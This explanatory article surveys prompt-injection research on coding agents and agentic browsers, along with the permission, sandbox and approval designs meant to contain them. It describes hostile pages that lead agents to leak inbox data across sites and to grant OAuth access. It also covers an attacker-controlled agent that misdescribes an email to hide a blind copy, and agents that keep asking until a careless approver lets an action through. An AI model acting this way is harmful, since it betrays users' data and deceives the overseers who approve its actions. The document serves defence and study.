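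Most of the jump from 0.67% to 96.7% came from writing the email for this particular assistant rather than from persistence. The attacker's first email, written before it had any feedback, already worked in 61.4% of cases. A real attacker who knows which agent his victims use could tailor his emails in the same way. The emails also worked on models that the attacker had never tried them on, with success rates of 63.3% against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

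Korgul and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted link or button, which is far less than running a program. Across all six models, 948 of 3,780 attempts succeeded, or about 25%. The rate was lowest for GPT-5, at 13%, and highest for DeepSeek-R1, at 43%. Llama 4 Maverick's fairly low rate of 17% may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. The results also support the point about tailoring, since mentioning details of the user's task made attacks up to nearly six times as successful. The makers have since replaced all six models.

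A low rate per attempt is less comforting when attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

At a success rate of 0.09% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that a model has detected once will probably fail the next time too. But an attacker who plants text in a popular project gets a new attempt with every user who opens it, without doing anything more.

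No person could refuse the action in any of these tests, so the results estimate $s$ in the risk formula, the chance that hostile content gets an action started. They don't measure $f$, the chance that the user lets it through.

### Whether anyone can eliminate it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no agent can block every attack without also refusing some legitimate requests. They imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head really has approved the refund. In the other, an attacker has made the claim up, and nothing the agent can check contradicts it. Since the agent sees the same thing both times, it must act with the same probability in both. Call that probability $p$. The agent carries out the attack with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability $1 - p$, and the two error rates always add up to 1:

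$$p + (1 - p) = 1$$

A more cautious agent only exchanges one error for the other.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and note that whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. For example, a digital signature from the department head would let the agent tell the two cases apart. They also claim informally that attackers will always find something the agent can't check, which is a prediction about how people will use agents.

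The makers of an agent could decide in advance which actions outside text may influence, so security doesn't have to depend on the agent's judgment. Browsers already work in a similar way. They can't distinguish a malicious page from a harmless one, so they limit both. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2026 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian discuss, applies this approach to agents. Its system plans from the user's request alone, so text that it reads later can supply information but can't add steps.

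Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such a system would also ignore a real approval from the department head. They are right that this is a drawback, but it is a small one for many tasks. Someone who wants a summary of his email loses nothing if the emails can't make his agent send anything. The drawback is much bigger for someone who asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project, because following the project's instructions is the task. And if the user's request includes running the project's code, the plan will include the malicious script from the start.

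Another way to check a claim is to ask the user, and this is the strongest argument for approval prompts. It works when the user knows the answer. For example, a prompt can expose a false claim that the user agreed to send an email, even if that claim would fool the model. But users don't know what a stranger's setup script contains unless they read it.

### What an agent can touch and when it must ask

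UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* teach students to configure what an agent can touch separately from when it must ask for approval. In Codex, the sandbox mode can be read-only, workspace-write (the agent can change files in the project) or full access. The separate approval policy can be "untrusted", where Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set, "on-request", where it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or "never".

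The settings combine freely, so how often an agent asks for approval is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Codex in read-only mode can't change anything, even if it never asks. The same "never" policy with the full-access mode, a combination OpenAI calls full access, lets the agent do whatever the user can. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends workspace-write with on-request approval for most tasks.

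Most of Claude Code's controls are permission rules, which set what the agent's tools may do and when the user gets a prompt. It also has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user has to turn it on.

| | Claude Code in Manual mode | Codex with workspace-write and on-request |
|---|---|---|
| What a running command can touch | Whatever the user's account can | It can write only in the workspace and temporary folders, and has no network access |
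| When the agent must ask | Before editing files and running most commands | Before writing outside the workspace or using the network |
| What an allow rule does | Skips the prompt | Skips the prompt and runs the command outside the sandbox |
| When rules conflict | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow | Forbid beats prompt, and prompt beats allow |

When rules conflict, both products apply the stricter one. In Claude Code this holds even if the looser rule is more specific, so a user who denies all commands for Amazon's cloud can't make an exception for the one that lists files. A command that chains several others needs permission for each part.

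A Claude Code user who adds an allow rule for a package installer gets fewer prompts, and the installer has the same access as before. In Codex, according to OpenAI, the same kind of rule also makes the installer run outside the sandbox every time. The sandbox may be the user's only protection at that point, and he could easily give it up just to get rid of an annoying prompt.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox also reduces the number of prompts. By default, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if the user has a general rule to ask before every shell command. More specific rules, such as one to ask before pushing code to a shared repository, still bring up a prompt.

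Changes to these products can lead users to make mistakes. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that offer the same three levels of access as the older sandbox modes. UT Austin warns that Codex ignores the profiles if the older settings are still in a user's configuration, so a user could write a careful profile that has no effect.

### One approval, a saved rule or a whole folder

A one-time approval is the narrowest answer a user can give to a prompt. It covers a single action, so the agent needs a new approval to run the same command again.

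Claude Code often offers a second option, to approve the command and not ask again. When a user chooses it for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, Claude Code saves an allow rule for every command that starts with those words. The rule applies to all later sessions in that repository, while approval for editing files ends with the session. Claude Code leaves out the second option when the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow.

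A saved rule matches the text of a command, but what the command does can change after the user saves the rule. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as its tests, and those files can change. A rule can also be much broader than its author intended. A rule for `git log *` allows only commands for viewing a project's history, while one for `git *` allows every command in Git, the program that records and shares versions of code.

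Deny rules have the opposite weakness. Anthropic warns that a rule against a command isn't a security boundary, because a differently written command can run the same program. A rule against reading a folder of keys applies to Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not to a script that opens the files itself.

The instructor of the UT Austin course shows students a personal configuration that allows every shell command except those blocked by about 20 deny rules against disasters such as erasing the home folder. The instructor advises students in the slides not to start this way, but is comfortable doing it because all the important work is on a server and changes are reviewed afterwards. This is sensible protection against deletion, but backups don't help if a script steals passwords. Anthropic seems to regard broad allow rules as risky too, since Claude Code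 suspends them in auto mode and keeps only narrow ones.

Trusting a folder covers much more than a single command. A project can come with its own Claude Code settings, including allow rules and commands that run automatically. An attacker could use an allow rule to approve his own script in advance, so Claude Code ignores a project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them and confirms that he trusts the folder. Rules that only restrict the agent apply immediately because they can't do any harm. In a Git repository, the user's trust covers the whole repository except for other repositories nested inside it.

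Someone who accepts the dialog without reading the list could therefore not see prompts he expects later. Claude Code never shows the dialog when another program runs it with no one at the keyboard. Anthropic advises people to decide what an unfamiliar repository may run before they use the agent this way.

Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. It recommends workspace-write for folders under version control and read-only for the rest. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes, since version control makes the agent's changes easy to undo. But version control is weak evidence that the code is safe, because a malicious project downloaded from a code-sharing site is normally under version control too. OpenAI also keeps a few folders inside the workspace read-only, including the one for Codex's own settings, which should make it harder for a command in the sandbox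 to loosen the rules for the next command.

### What the approved script can reach

If the user approves the setup script in Claude Code's Manual mode with the sandbox off, the script can read access keys left in environment variables (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts) and a file of Amazon cloud credentials. Both are among the things that Alpert would want to keep from an agent.

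| | Hostile script in a web page | Same attack as an approved setup script |
|---|---|---|
| The user's documents | Only files or folders he picks for the page | Every file his account can read |
| Saved keys and credentials | No access | Can read those stored in files or passed on to the script |
| Sites where he is logged in | Can't read their content | May be able to steal the browser's login data |
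| Network | Can contact other sites but mostly can't read their replies, and needs permission for local devices | Can contact any address the computer can, including local devices |
| Changes to files | Only where he has given the page access | Can alter or delete anything his account can |
| After he closes the window | Mostly stops | Can set itself to start again at the next login |
| Other accounts and system files | No access | Usually needs an administrator's password or a flaw in the system |

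Some of the user's data is better protected than the table suggests. Password managers encrypt what they store, so a stolen copy is of little use without the master password. macOS asks the user before letting a program open the Documents folder or record the screen. However, a programmer may well have already given the terminal access to his documents, and a script run from it has the same access.

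The script can also do damage beyond the computer. If it finds the key the user needs to publish code, the attacker can add code to the user's projects and reach everyone who installs them. Wiping the computer won't undo that, and the user has to cancel the key with whoever issued it.

In Codex with workspace-write, the script would start with no network access, so it couldn't send anything to the attacker. But legitimate setup scripts usually fail without network access because they need to download other software. Codex then prompts the user to let the script run with network access, and he has little reason to refuse a request he would expect from a setup script. UT Austin's course has students turn on network access in advance so that setup scripts don't fail. The sandbox then still stops the script from changing files outside the workspace, but the script can send the attacker any file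 that the sandbox lets it read.

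## AI agents inside a logged-in browser

An agent can do a lot of harm without running any program on the user's computer. In an agentic browser, it often works in the same windows where the user is logged in to his email, his bank and his employer's systems. It can use those accounts without stealing his login data, because the websites treat its clicks as his.

### How data gets from one site to another

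Suppose a user has his email open in one tab and a hotel's website in another. He asks the agent to check whether the hotel's free dates fit the flight confirmation in his inbox. An attacker owns the hotel's website and has put text meant for agents on the page. The agent reads both tabs, mistakes the hostile text for part of its task, and types details from the inbox into a form on the hotel's page, which sends them to the attacker.

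The same-origin policy worked throughout. No code from the hotel's page read the email, and the two sites stayed in separate renderers. The email reached the model because the agent can read whatever the user can read. The agent then entered the details into the hotel's page as if the user had typed them. In an ordinary browser, the University of Washington notes, the user has to move information between tabs, for example by copying and pasting a bank account number. The agent now does this copying, which the same-origin policy never restricted.

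Hostile text can also get the agent to act on another site, such as by sending an email from the user's account. In an older attack of this kind, cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request that carries the user's login cookies. Websites defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form. Hossen points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) that this check doesn't stop an agent, because the agent opens the real form and submits it as the user would.

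Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from a security firm, divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

- the user's conversation with the agent
- the outside servers that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each separate from the others
- the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages

In the hotel example, hostile text enters the conversation from the internet, private data enters it from the email site, and some of that data then goes to the attacker's server. Each step is a normal part of an agent's work, but together they let the attacker steal the data. Data can also flow from the conversation into the user's websites, for instance when the agent logs the user in. Trail of Bits got agents in several products to leak private data from sites where the user was logged in. It doesn't name the products because their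 makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has fixed them.

A browser maker can prevent the theft by blocking any one of these flows. If the agent can't read the email while it works on the hotel's page, or can't send anything to the hotel, the hostile text does little harm even when the model follows it.

### Seven browsers with different limits

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested which of these flows seven agentic browsers allowed in late January and early February 2026. They set up pages on two domains with short statements about which animals a fictional Alice likes. Some of the pages loaded a page from the other domain in a frame. If an agent's answer included an animal that only the framed page mentioned, the agent had read across origins. Another page had instructions to type words into its form, and the testers told each agent to do what the page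 said. They counted a behaviour if they saw it once. If they didn't see it, they tried at least three more times in new conversations.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads tabs from different sites together | Types into a page when the user asks | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
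| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Firefox had the strictest design. Its agent received only the text of a page the user chose to summarise, in a prompt visible to the user. Edge's Copilot read several tabs without asking but couldn't act on any of them. Claude for Chrome was the most powerful because it was a browser extension with access to every site and could run its own JavaScript in a page. Both Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password that the browser showed only as dots.

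Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete theft of data between origins only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, the outer page got the contents of a frame inside it, and in another, the frame got the contents of the outer page. The second is the more realistic threat because many ordinary pages contain frames with third-party advertisements, while sites with private data usually refuse to load inside another site's frame or don't receive the visitor's login there.

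The demonstration showed that once Atlas's agent followed a page's instructions, nothing else in the browser stopped the data from crossing between sites. It didn't show how often a real attacker would get that far, because the testers used a simplified prompt injection. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full injection attack. That is a fair objection to claims about how likely an attack is to succeed, but it is a weak defence of the design, because injection success rates vary so much with the attacker's effort.

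Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for such an attack, since their agents could read frames from other origins and type into pages, but the agents refused to follow the page's instructions in the simple test. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that a more sophisticated injection might succeed. They also ran Claude for Chrome in its "Act without asking" setting, so users who leave confirmations on have another chance to stop an attack.

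Microsoft paid for part of the research, and its browser was rated among the safer ones. There is no sign that the funding affected the results, and the test pages are public, so others can repeat the work. The ratings may go out of date quickly. Chrome's agent, for example, gained the ability to type into pages during the tests.

Some products also mixed information from different sites in the agent's memory. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed animals from pages the testers had visited earlier. An agent could similarly repeat a false phone number from a fake banking site weeks later, when the user asks how to reach their bank. This can happen without prompt injection if the agent's memory keeps a false statement but not its source.

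### Ordinary bugs with larger effects

An attacker can also reach the agent through a flaw in the browser. Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions with agents. They assumed the attacker had already taken over the renderer that shows the attacker's own page. In a normal browser with site isolation, the attacker would need another flaw to reach the user's other sites. They found that control of this one renderer let the attacker give orders to the agent in eight of the nine products and read private data stored by the agent in all nine.

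What an attacker could do depended on the agent's abilities. Vibe mainly summarises tabs, while BrowserOS can click, type and open pages, so an attacker could use BrowserOS to act in any account where the user was logged in.

These results don't cover Atlas, Comet or Chrome's own agent, and the tests used an older version of Chromium with known flaws. But they show how an agent can cancel the benefit of a later barrier. On newer versions of Windows, for example, the BlueMoon exploit kit couldn't get out of the renderer. An attacker in the renderer could still have reached the user's email if the user had one of the more capable products that Lee and colleagues tested.

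The fix is fairly simple in principle. Before acting on a message, the agent can check which renderer sent it, because Chrome's main process records the sender and a hijacked renderer can't change that record. BrowserOS has addressed the reported flaws, but Lee and colleagues found that its redesigned version had a similar weakness, which an attacker could exploit without any browser flaw.

Chrome's own agent has had a serious bug too. According to The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026), a malicious extension with only basic permissions could have taken over the Gemini panel. It could then have used the camera and microphone without the user's permission, taken screenshots of any site and opened local files. Gal Weizman, a researcher at Palo Alto Networks, reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google fixed it in early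 January. The panel had this access, which ordinary pages lack, because the agent needed it.

Slow updates add to the danger. Trail of Bits says many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes.

### How Chrome tries to limit its agent

Google doesn't claim that Gemini can resist every prompt injection. Chrome's guidance for developers calls it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*). Chrome's designers therefore added limits outside the model that plans the agent's steps, as Parker explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025).

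One safeguard limits which sites the agent may use for a task. A gating function, which receives no web content, sorts the relevant origins into two sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on pages from read-writable ones. If a user asks the agent to add a recipe's ingredients to his shopping cart, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. His email would be in neither set, so hostile text in the recipe couldn't make the agent open his email. Chrome also hides unrelated origins' frames, such as advertisements, from the model.

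The hotel example is harder, because the user's request involves both the email and the hotel. If the gating function makes the hotel read-only, the agent can compare the dates but can't type anything into the form. If the user wants to book a room, the hotel has to be read-writable, and the sets no longer prevent the theft. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that it is unclear how the gating function decides what is relevant, or how well that decision holds up against hostile input.

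A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so Chrome blocks any address the model writes unless it is known to be public. A fixed rule enforces this, so hostile text can't override it.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the raw web content, so a page can't feed it text directly. If the critic rejects an action because it doesn't serve the goal, the planning model has to propose a different one. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

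The critic should be good at catching an agent that suddenly leaves a shopping task to open the user's email, but it may be worse at catching attacks that stay close to the task. Entering a traveller's details in a hotel's form looks like part of making a booking, and the critic has less information than the planning model for detecting that the details are excessive. A false review that leads the agent to choose a bad hotel might also get past the critic, because the user asked for a hotel booking.

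As a last check, Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent enters sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or medical records. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which is never exposed to the model. The agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, and either get permission or have the user finish the step. The check against the list of sensitive sites is fixed, but recognising a consequential action partly depends on models, so the agent may sometimes go ahead without asking.

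Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that needs no judgment about relevance. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could contact any site if the list were empty, only the listed site if it had one origin, and no site if it had two or more.

This would stop the hotel theft, since the agent couldn't send anything after reading both tabs. But it would also stop the shopping task, because the agent couldn't open the shop after reading the recipe. Google's design offers less certain protection but allows such tasks, which are much of the appeal of an agentic browser.

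### What has shipped and how well it works

Parker says the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it lacked the read-only category that would help in the hotel example. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how people used it. Auto browse, the Chrome feature that lets Gemini act on pages, launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google first offered it to paying subscribers in the United States and later extended it to subscribers in India.

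Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome within weeks of the launch and found that Gemini could read frames from other origins. This fits the simpler version, although they couldn't see whether the gating function had judged the frames relevant. By August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic, the limits on origins and the required approvals as Chrome's main protections for its agent. It doesn't mention separate read-only and read-writable sets.

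Google runs automated attacks against the agent and uses the results to judge changes, but neither Parker nor Berschadski says how often attacks succeed. Google offers up to $20,000 for breaching the agent's security boundaries, whereas it paid Xbow $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain. The gap suggests that Google doesn't yet consider the agent's boundaries as hard to break as the sandbox, though rewards also depend on how much harm a flaw can do.

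The best independent comparison comes from the security company Zenity. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that at a conference in August 2026, Zenity's researchers showed agents taking harmful actions in all five products they tested. In Chrome, Gemini deleted a user's cloud servers. Chrome still did best. The researchers couldn't get its agent to tamper with local files and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address. Google was also the only one of the five makers to fix every flaw Zenity reported. Some of the others said they couldn't reproduce a flaw or didn't consider it worth fixing. These demonstrations by skilled attackers show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

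Lee and colleagues tested a checker that resembles Chrome's critic. They stopped the planning model from reading web pages and had a second model compare each action with the user's request, the plan and the earlier actions. They ran 100 ordinary web tasks on two products and put an injection into the pages for each.

| | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the checker | Tasks completed, without and with the checker |
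|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% and 0% | 20% and 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% and 0% | 27% and 29% |

In BrowserOS, keeping web content away from the planning model stopped 85 of the 100 attacks, and the checker blocked the other 15. This supports Chrome's decision to keep its critic and gating function away from untrusted pages. But each attack aimed at a single action, opening an unrelated page, which is about the easiest kind for a checker to recognise. Lee and colleagues also adapted their injections to the products' existing defences but not to the new one.

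No successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

Showing that a checker fails as rarely as a browser sandbox would take a far larger test. The loss in usefulness is also uncertain. BrowserOS went from completing 20 tasks to 14. Lee and colleagues call this drop modest, but it is nearly a third of the tasks the agent could do. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

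### Limits in Atlas, Claude and Comet

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also describe the settings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity offered in early 2026. OpenAI let people use Atlas's Agent Mode without their logins. The agent then saw only the logged-out version of each page, so hostile text could not make it read the user's email or spend the user's money. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of isolation as a short-term measure. The drawback is that the agent can't do anything in the user's accounts. Once the user switched to the logged-in setting, Atlas kept it on. OpenAI has since announced that it is retiring Atlas, according to SC Media.

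Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks, whereas Chrome asks the user before its agent enters such a site. A block is safer for someone who would approve without thinking, but it rules out useful tasks such as checking whether a payment has arrived. On other sites, users could approve the agent's plans or let it act without asking, an option Anthropic labelled high risk. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly warn against Claude for Chrome because of what an extension can do in every page.

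Perplexity's Comet would type into pages but not password fields, and its agent could read another tab only if that tab came from the same origin. However, the agent could also read and change local files, and Zenity showed that an attack could use this access to take over the whole computer. Perplexity has fixed that flaw.

Google takes another approach with its separate Gemini agent, which by default browses and runs code in a virtual machine in Google's cloud, according to the company's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. A hostile page that misleads the agent therefore has no direct route to the files on the user's computer. The agent can still read the user's email if the task calls for it, so Google also uses fixed rules to restrict where the agent can send data.

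### When the agent answers a consent screen

Many websites have their own approval prompts. For example, when a calendar app requests permission to read someone's email, the email provider shows a consent screen that names the app and the access requested. The provider treats a click on the approve button as the account holder's decision. An agent in that person's logged-in browser can click the same button, and the provider receives a request that looks exactly the same.

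Hossen tested this with agents built on an open-source framework, using one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Without a defence, the agents gave an outside party access that the user had not authorised in all 73 attack runs. The websites were imitations, and the framework didn't ask the user to confirm anything, so the result may not apply to products that do. Chrome's agent might pause before granting account access, since that is a consequential action, but Parker doesn't list it among his examples.

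A mistaken grant of access can be worse than a single leaked email because the outside party keeps its access until the user finds the grant and cancels it, even after the agent has finished and the user has closed the browser. Agents can also undermine other checks that assume a person is present. Zenity's researchers found that an agent with access to the user's email could get past logins that rely on an emailed code.

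Hossen proposes having the website check each approval. Before the agent starts, the user's side tells the website which app and account the task covers. The website then rejects any approval that doesn't match, whatever the agent has read in the meantime. In tests, this stopped all 70 attacks and allowed all 73 grants that users had asked for. Telling the model to accept only the user's authority was much less reliable.

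The check works only if the site can detect that an agent is acting and can receive the user's task through a channel that hostile pages can't influence. Few websites meet these conditions today. The user also has to name the app he wants. If he only asks the agent to "complete any pending setup tasks", the check rejects every grant, including the legitimate ones.

It also doesn't cover the agent's report to the user. In most of the tests where the website had refused a consent request, the agent's final summary still advised approving the access. If the user follows that advice, he clicks the button himself, and the website has no grounds to reject the approval.

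## What an approval dialog shows and what it authorises

An approval prompt shows the user a few lines of text, but he authorises something more exact, such as a command with all its options or an email with every recipient field filled in. The approval protects him only if the text matches the action that runs.

What an approval dialog shows can differ from what it authorises in three ways. The dialog can omit important details, for instance by showing the name of a setup script but not its contents. It can describe the action wrongly, which is a particular danger when the model writes the description and hostile text has misled the model. Or the description can be complete and correct, but the software runs something else after the user clicks. Researchers have demonstrated such mismatches in agents already on the market.

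Showing more detail fixes an omission but doesn't help if the detail is false, and even a perfect description is worthless if the action can change afterwards. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, combines the requirements into one property, consent integrity. A system has it if it meets four conditions:

- Trusted software outside the agent works out what to show the user from the action itself.
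- The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will delete.
- The agent can't alter the dialog or answer it.
- Only the approved action can run under the approval.

The idea comes from digital signatures and from hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. A wallet shows the details of a payment on its own screen before signing it, in case someone has tampered with the computer it is plugged into. This is harder to do for agents, because an attacker may have manipulated the same software that normally describes the action, and because the effect of a shell command is often less obvious than the amount and payee of a payment.

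### An email with an extra recipient

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example. A user asks his agent to email a weekly report to his boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, prepares the email but adds a blind copy to an address the user never mentioned. In the approval prompt, the agent describes the action as sending the report to the boss. This description is accurate but omits the blind copy, so a user who compares it with his request will find nothing wrong.

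Trusted rendering means building the approval text from the real action, using software that the agent cannot influence. Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up that does this. Its approval card for the same email has both addresses in the heading and a line stating that there are two recipients. The agent's own explanation is still available in a box marked as untrusted.

An honest card isn't enough if the agent can add the extra recipient after the user approves. Effect binding prevents this by guaranteeing that the action executed is exactly the action approved. Agent Step-Up handles the email as follows:

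1. The agent submits the email to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway writes the action in a standard form that includes every recipient and other detail. From this it computes a digest, a short code that works like a fingerprint.
3. The user opens the approval card on his phone. The card comes straight from the gateway, so the agent never handles it.
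4. If the user approves, his phone signs a message containing the digest, using a passkey (a login key stored on the device).
5. The gateway checks the signature and sends the email it stored in step 2. If the agent has meanwhile submitted different details, the gateway refuses to run them.

If $A$ is the approved action, $B$ is the action about to run and $H$ is the function that computes the digest, the gateway requires

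$$H(B) = H(A)$$

Agent Step-Up uses SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different actions with the same SHA-256 digest. If two digests match, the actions are therefore the same, including every recipient.

Each approval also expires and works only once. A user can allow similar actions in future, but the gateway then fixes every detail except an amount up to a limit and some free text. Recipients, accounts, web addresses and file paths can never vary. This permission is much narrower than an allow rule in Claude Code, but it still makes a careless click more harmful than a single-use approval does. In one simulation, an approver who often clicked without reading let through 70% of attempts to reuse an approval for a new recipient when the system offered these broader permissions, and 30% when it didn't.

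European payment rules already apply a similar principle. The code a customer uses to confirm an online payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and the customer must see both. Kodathala and colleagues found that Google's payment protocol for agents and Microsoft's design for agent approvals also bind an approval to its action. The frameworks that developers use to build agents are less consistent. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding the researchers could measure, three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed a different action to run after approval. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, another coding agent.

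Kodathala and colleagues also proved Agent Step-Up's main properties with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The proof that nothing runs without the user's informed approval depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the card, an attacker cannot register a passkey in the user's name, and the page on the phone shows the same action that the phone signs. The third is necessary because the phone signs the message without displaying its contents. No proof can establish the first, because it depends on whether people read the card.

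### What the simulated approvers caught

Kodathala and colleagues tested no people. They used programs that imitate a person's decisions, and language models.

One test used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an injected action from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The agent described each injected action as if it were the one the user had asked for. The approver was a program that compared its input with the user's task. When it was given the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. When it was given the trusted card, 3% succeeded, all of them actions that the system's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

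This approver is better than any human because it compares every detail every time. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced it with one that accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the trusted card made no difference, and 54% of attacks succeeded with or without it. Removing the agent's explanation from the card lowered the rate to 5%. Leaving the explanation out is the safer choice for a designer who is unsure what users will read.

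Leaving out facts about the action, however, let more attacks through. With another simulated approver, which reads the main fields and sometimes overlooks a difference, 6% of attacks got past the full card. 20% got past a card with only the payee and the amount, because the attacker's changes were often in details that it didn't show.

Some products already use automated reviewers, so tests on language models are relevant to those products as well as standing in for tests on people. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 23 attacks and 11 harmless but slightly unusual-looking requests to review. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. All 15 approved the email with the extra recipient when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

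The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the trusted card, but none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals were probably a side effect of the test, because Kodathala and colleagues had used placeholder text instead of real messages and reports. The models gave this as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the improvement in catching attacks. Even if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks.

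Repeated requests remained a serious weakness. Without limits, an agent that kept asking the approver who sometimes overlooks a difference always succeeded. Agent Step-Up merges identical requests, restricts how many can be open at once, and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Limits help only so much because an agent may need only a few attempts. If an approver misses one harmful request in five, and the misses are independent, an agent with three chances gets at least one approval 49% of the time.

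Using the phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted dialog on the user's computer. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the computer version didn't offer permission for similar actions. This was to be expected, since none of the attacks tampered with the computer's display. On a real computer, a command that an agent runs with the user's rights might be able to interfere with the software that shows the dialog, and a separate phone would then be worth using.

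### Commands that software can't explain

An approval card can list an email's recipients because they are part of the email, but for a shell command it may show only a reference to the code that matters, as with the hostile setup script.

Weng's prototype tries to fill this gap by checking the script's contents for operations such as network access, reading saved credentials, or writing outside the project, and showing what it finds. If it can't determine what an action does, it marks the action as uninspectable instead of presenting it as safe. The prototype would probably warn about the hostile script. But a legitimate setup script that downloads other software would also trigger a network warning, so the user would still have to judge which script to trust.

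The prototype skips the prompt for some familiar tools if it finds nothing dangerous in the command. Weng tested this on two public collections compiled by other people. One contains ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, which Weng turned into 1,330 commands. The prototype let 10.0% of them through without a warning. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal commands. The prototype marked 87.0% of those as uninspectable, nearly always because the tool wasn't on its trusted list.

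A longer list would reduce the needless warnings but let more misuse through. The 87.0% figure overstates how often a programmer would see such a warning, because the collection covers more than 6,500 tools and most people use a small number repeatedly. A list made for one person's habits could do better. Still, if warnings are frequent enough to cause approval fatigue, users may stop reading the accurate ones too.

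The prototype is about 500 lines of code, and Weng hasn't connected it to a commercial agent. Weng assumes that every action passes through the prototype and that the agent can't reach the dialog, which are two of the harder things to achieve in practice. Weng also says that consent integrity concerns whether the display is faithful, not whether people understand it.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

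Sometimes a user can't judge an action without knowing what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

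The auditor is the right recipient and the file name is accurate, but the file contains data the user had said not to send. Effect binding would ensure only that this exact file goes to the auditor.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action, the file's history, and a sentence that connects them. In the invoice example, the sentence states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user still has to decide whether sending it breaks his instruction.

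A separate monitor supplies these facts from its own record of what the agent's tools did, without using the agent's account. If the agent makes a file $z$ from sources $z_1$ to $z_k$, the monitor assumes that material from any of them may be in it. Writing $L$ for the set of everything a file may derive from, the rule is

$$L(z) \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k)$$

This is deliberately cautious. A file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor has to record how the agent made the file as well as what data it used.

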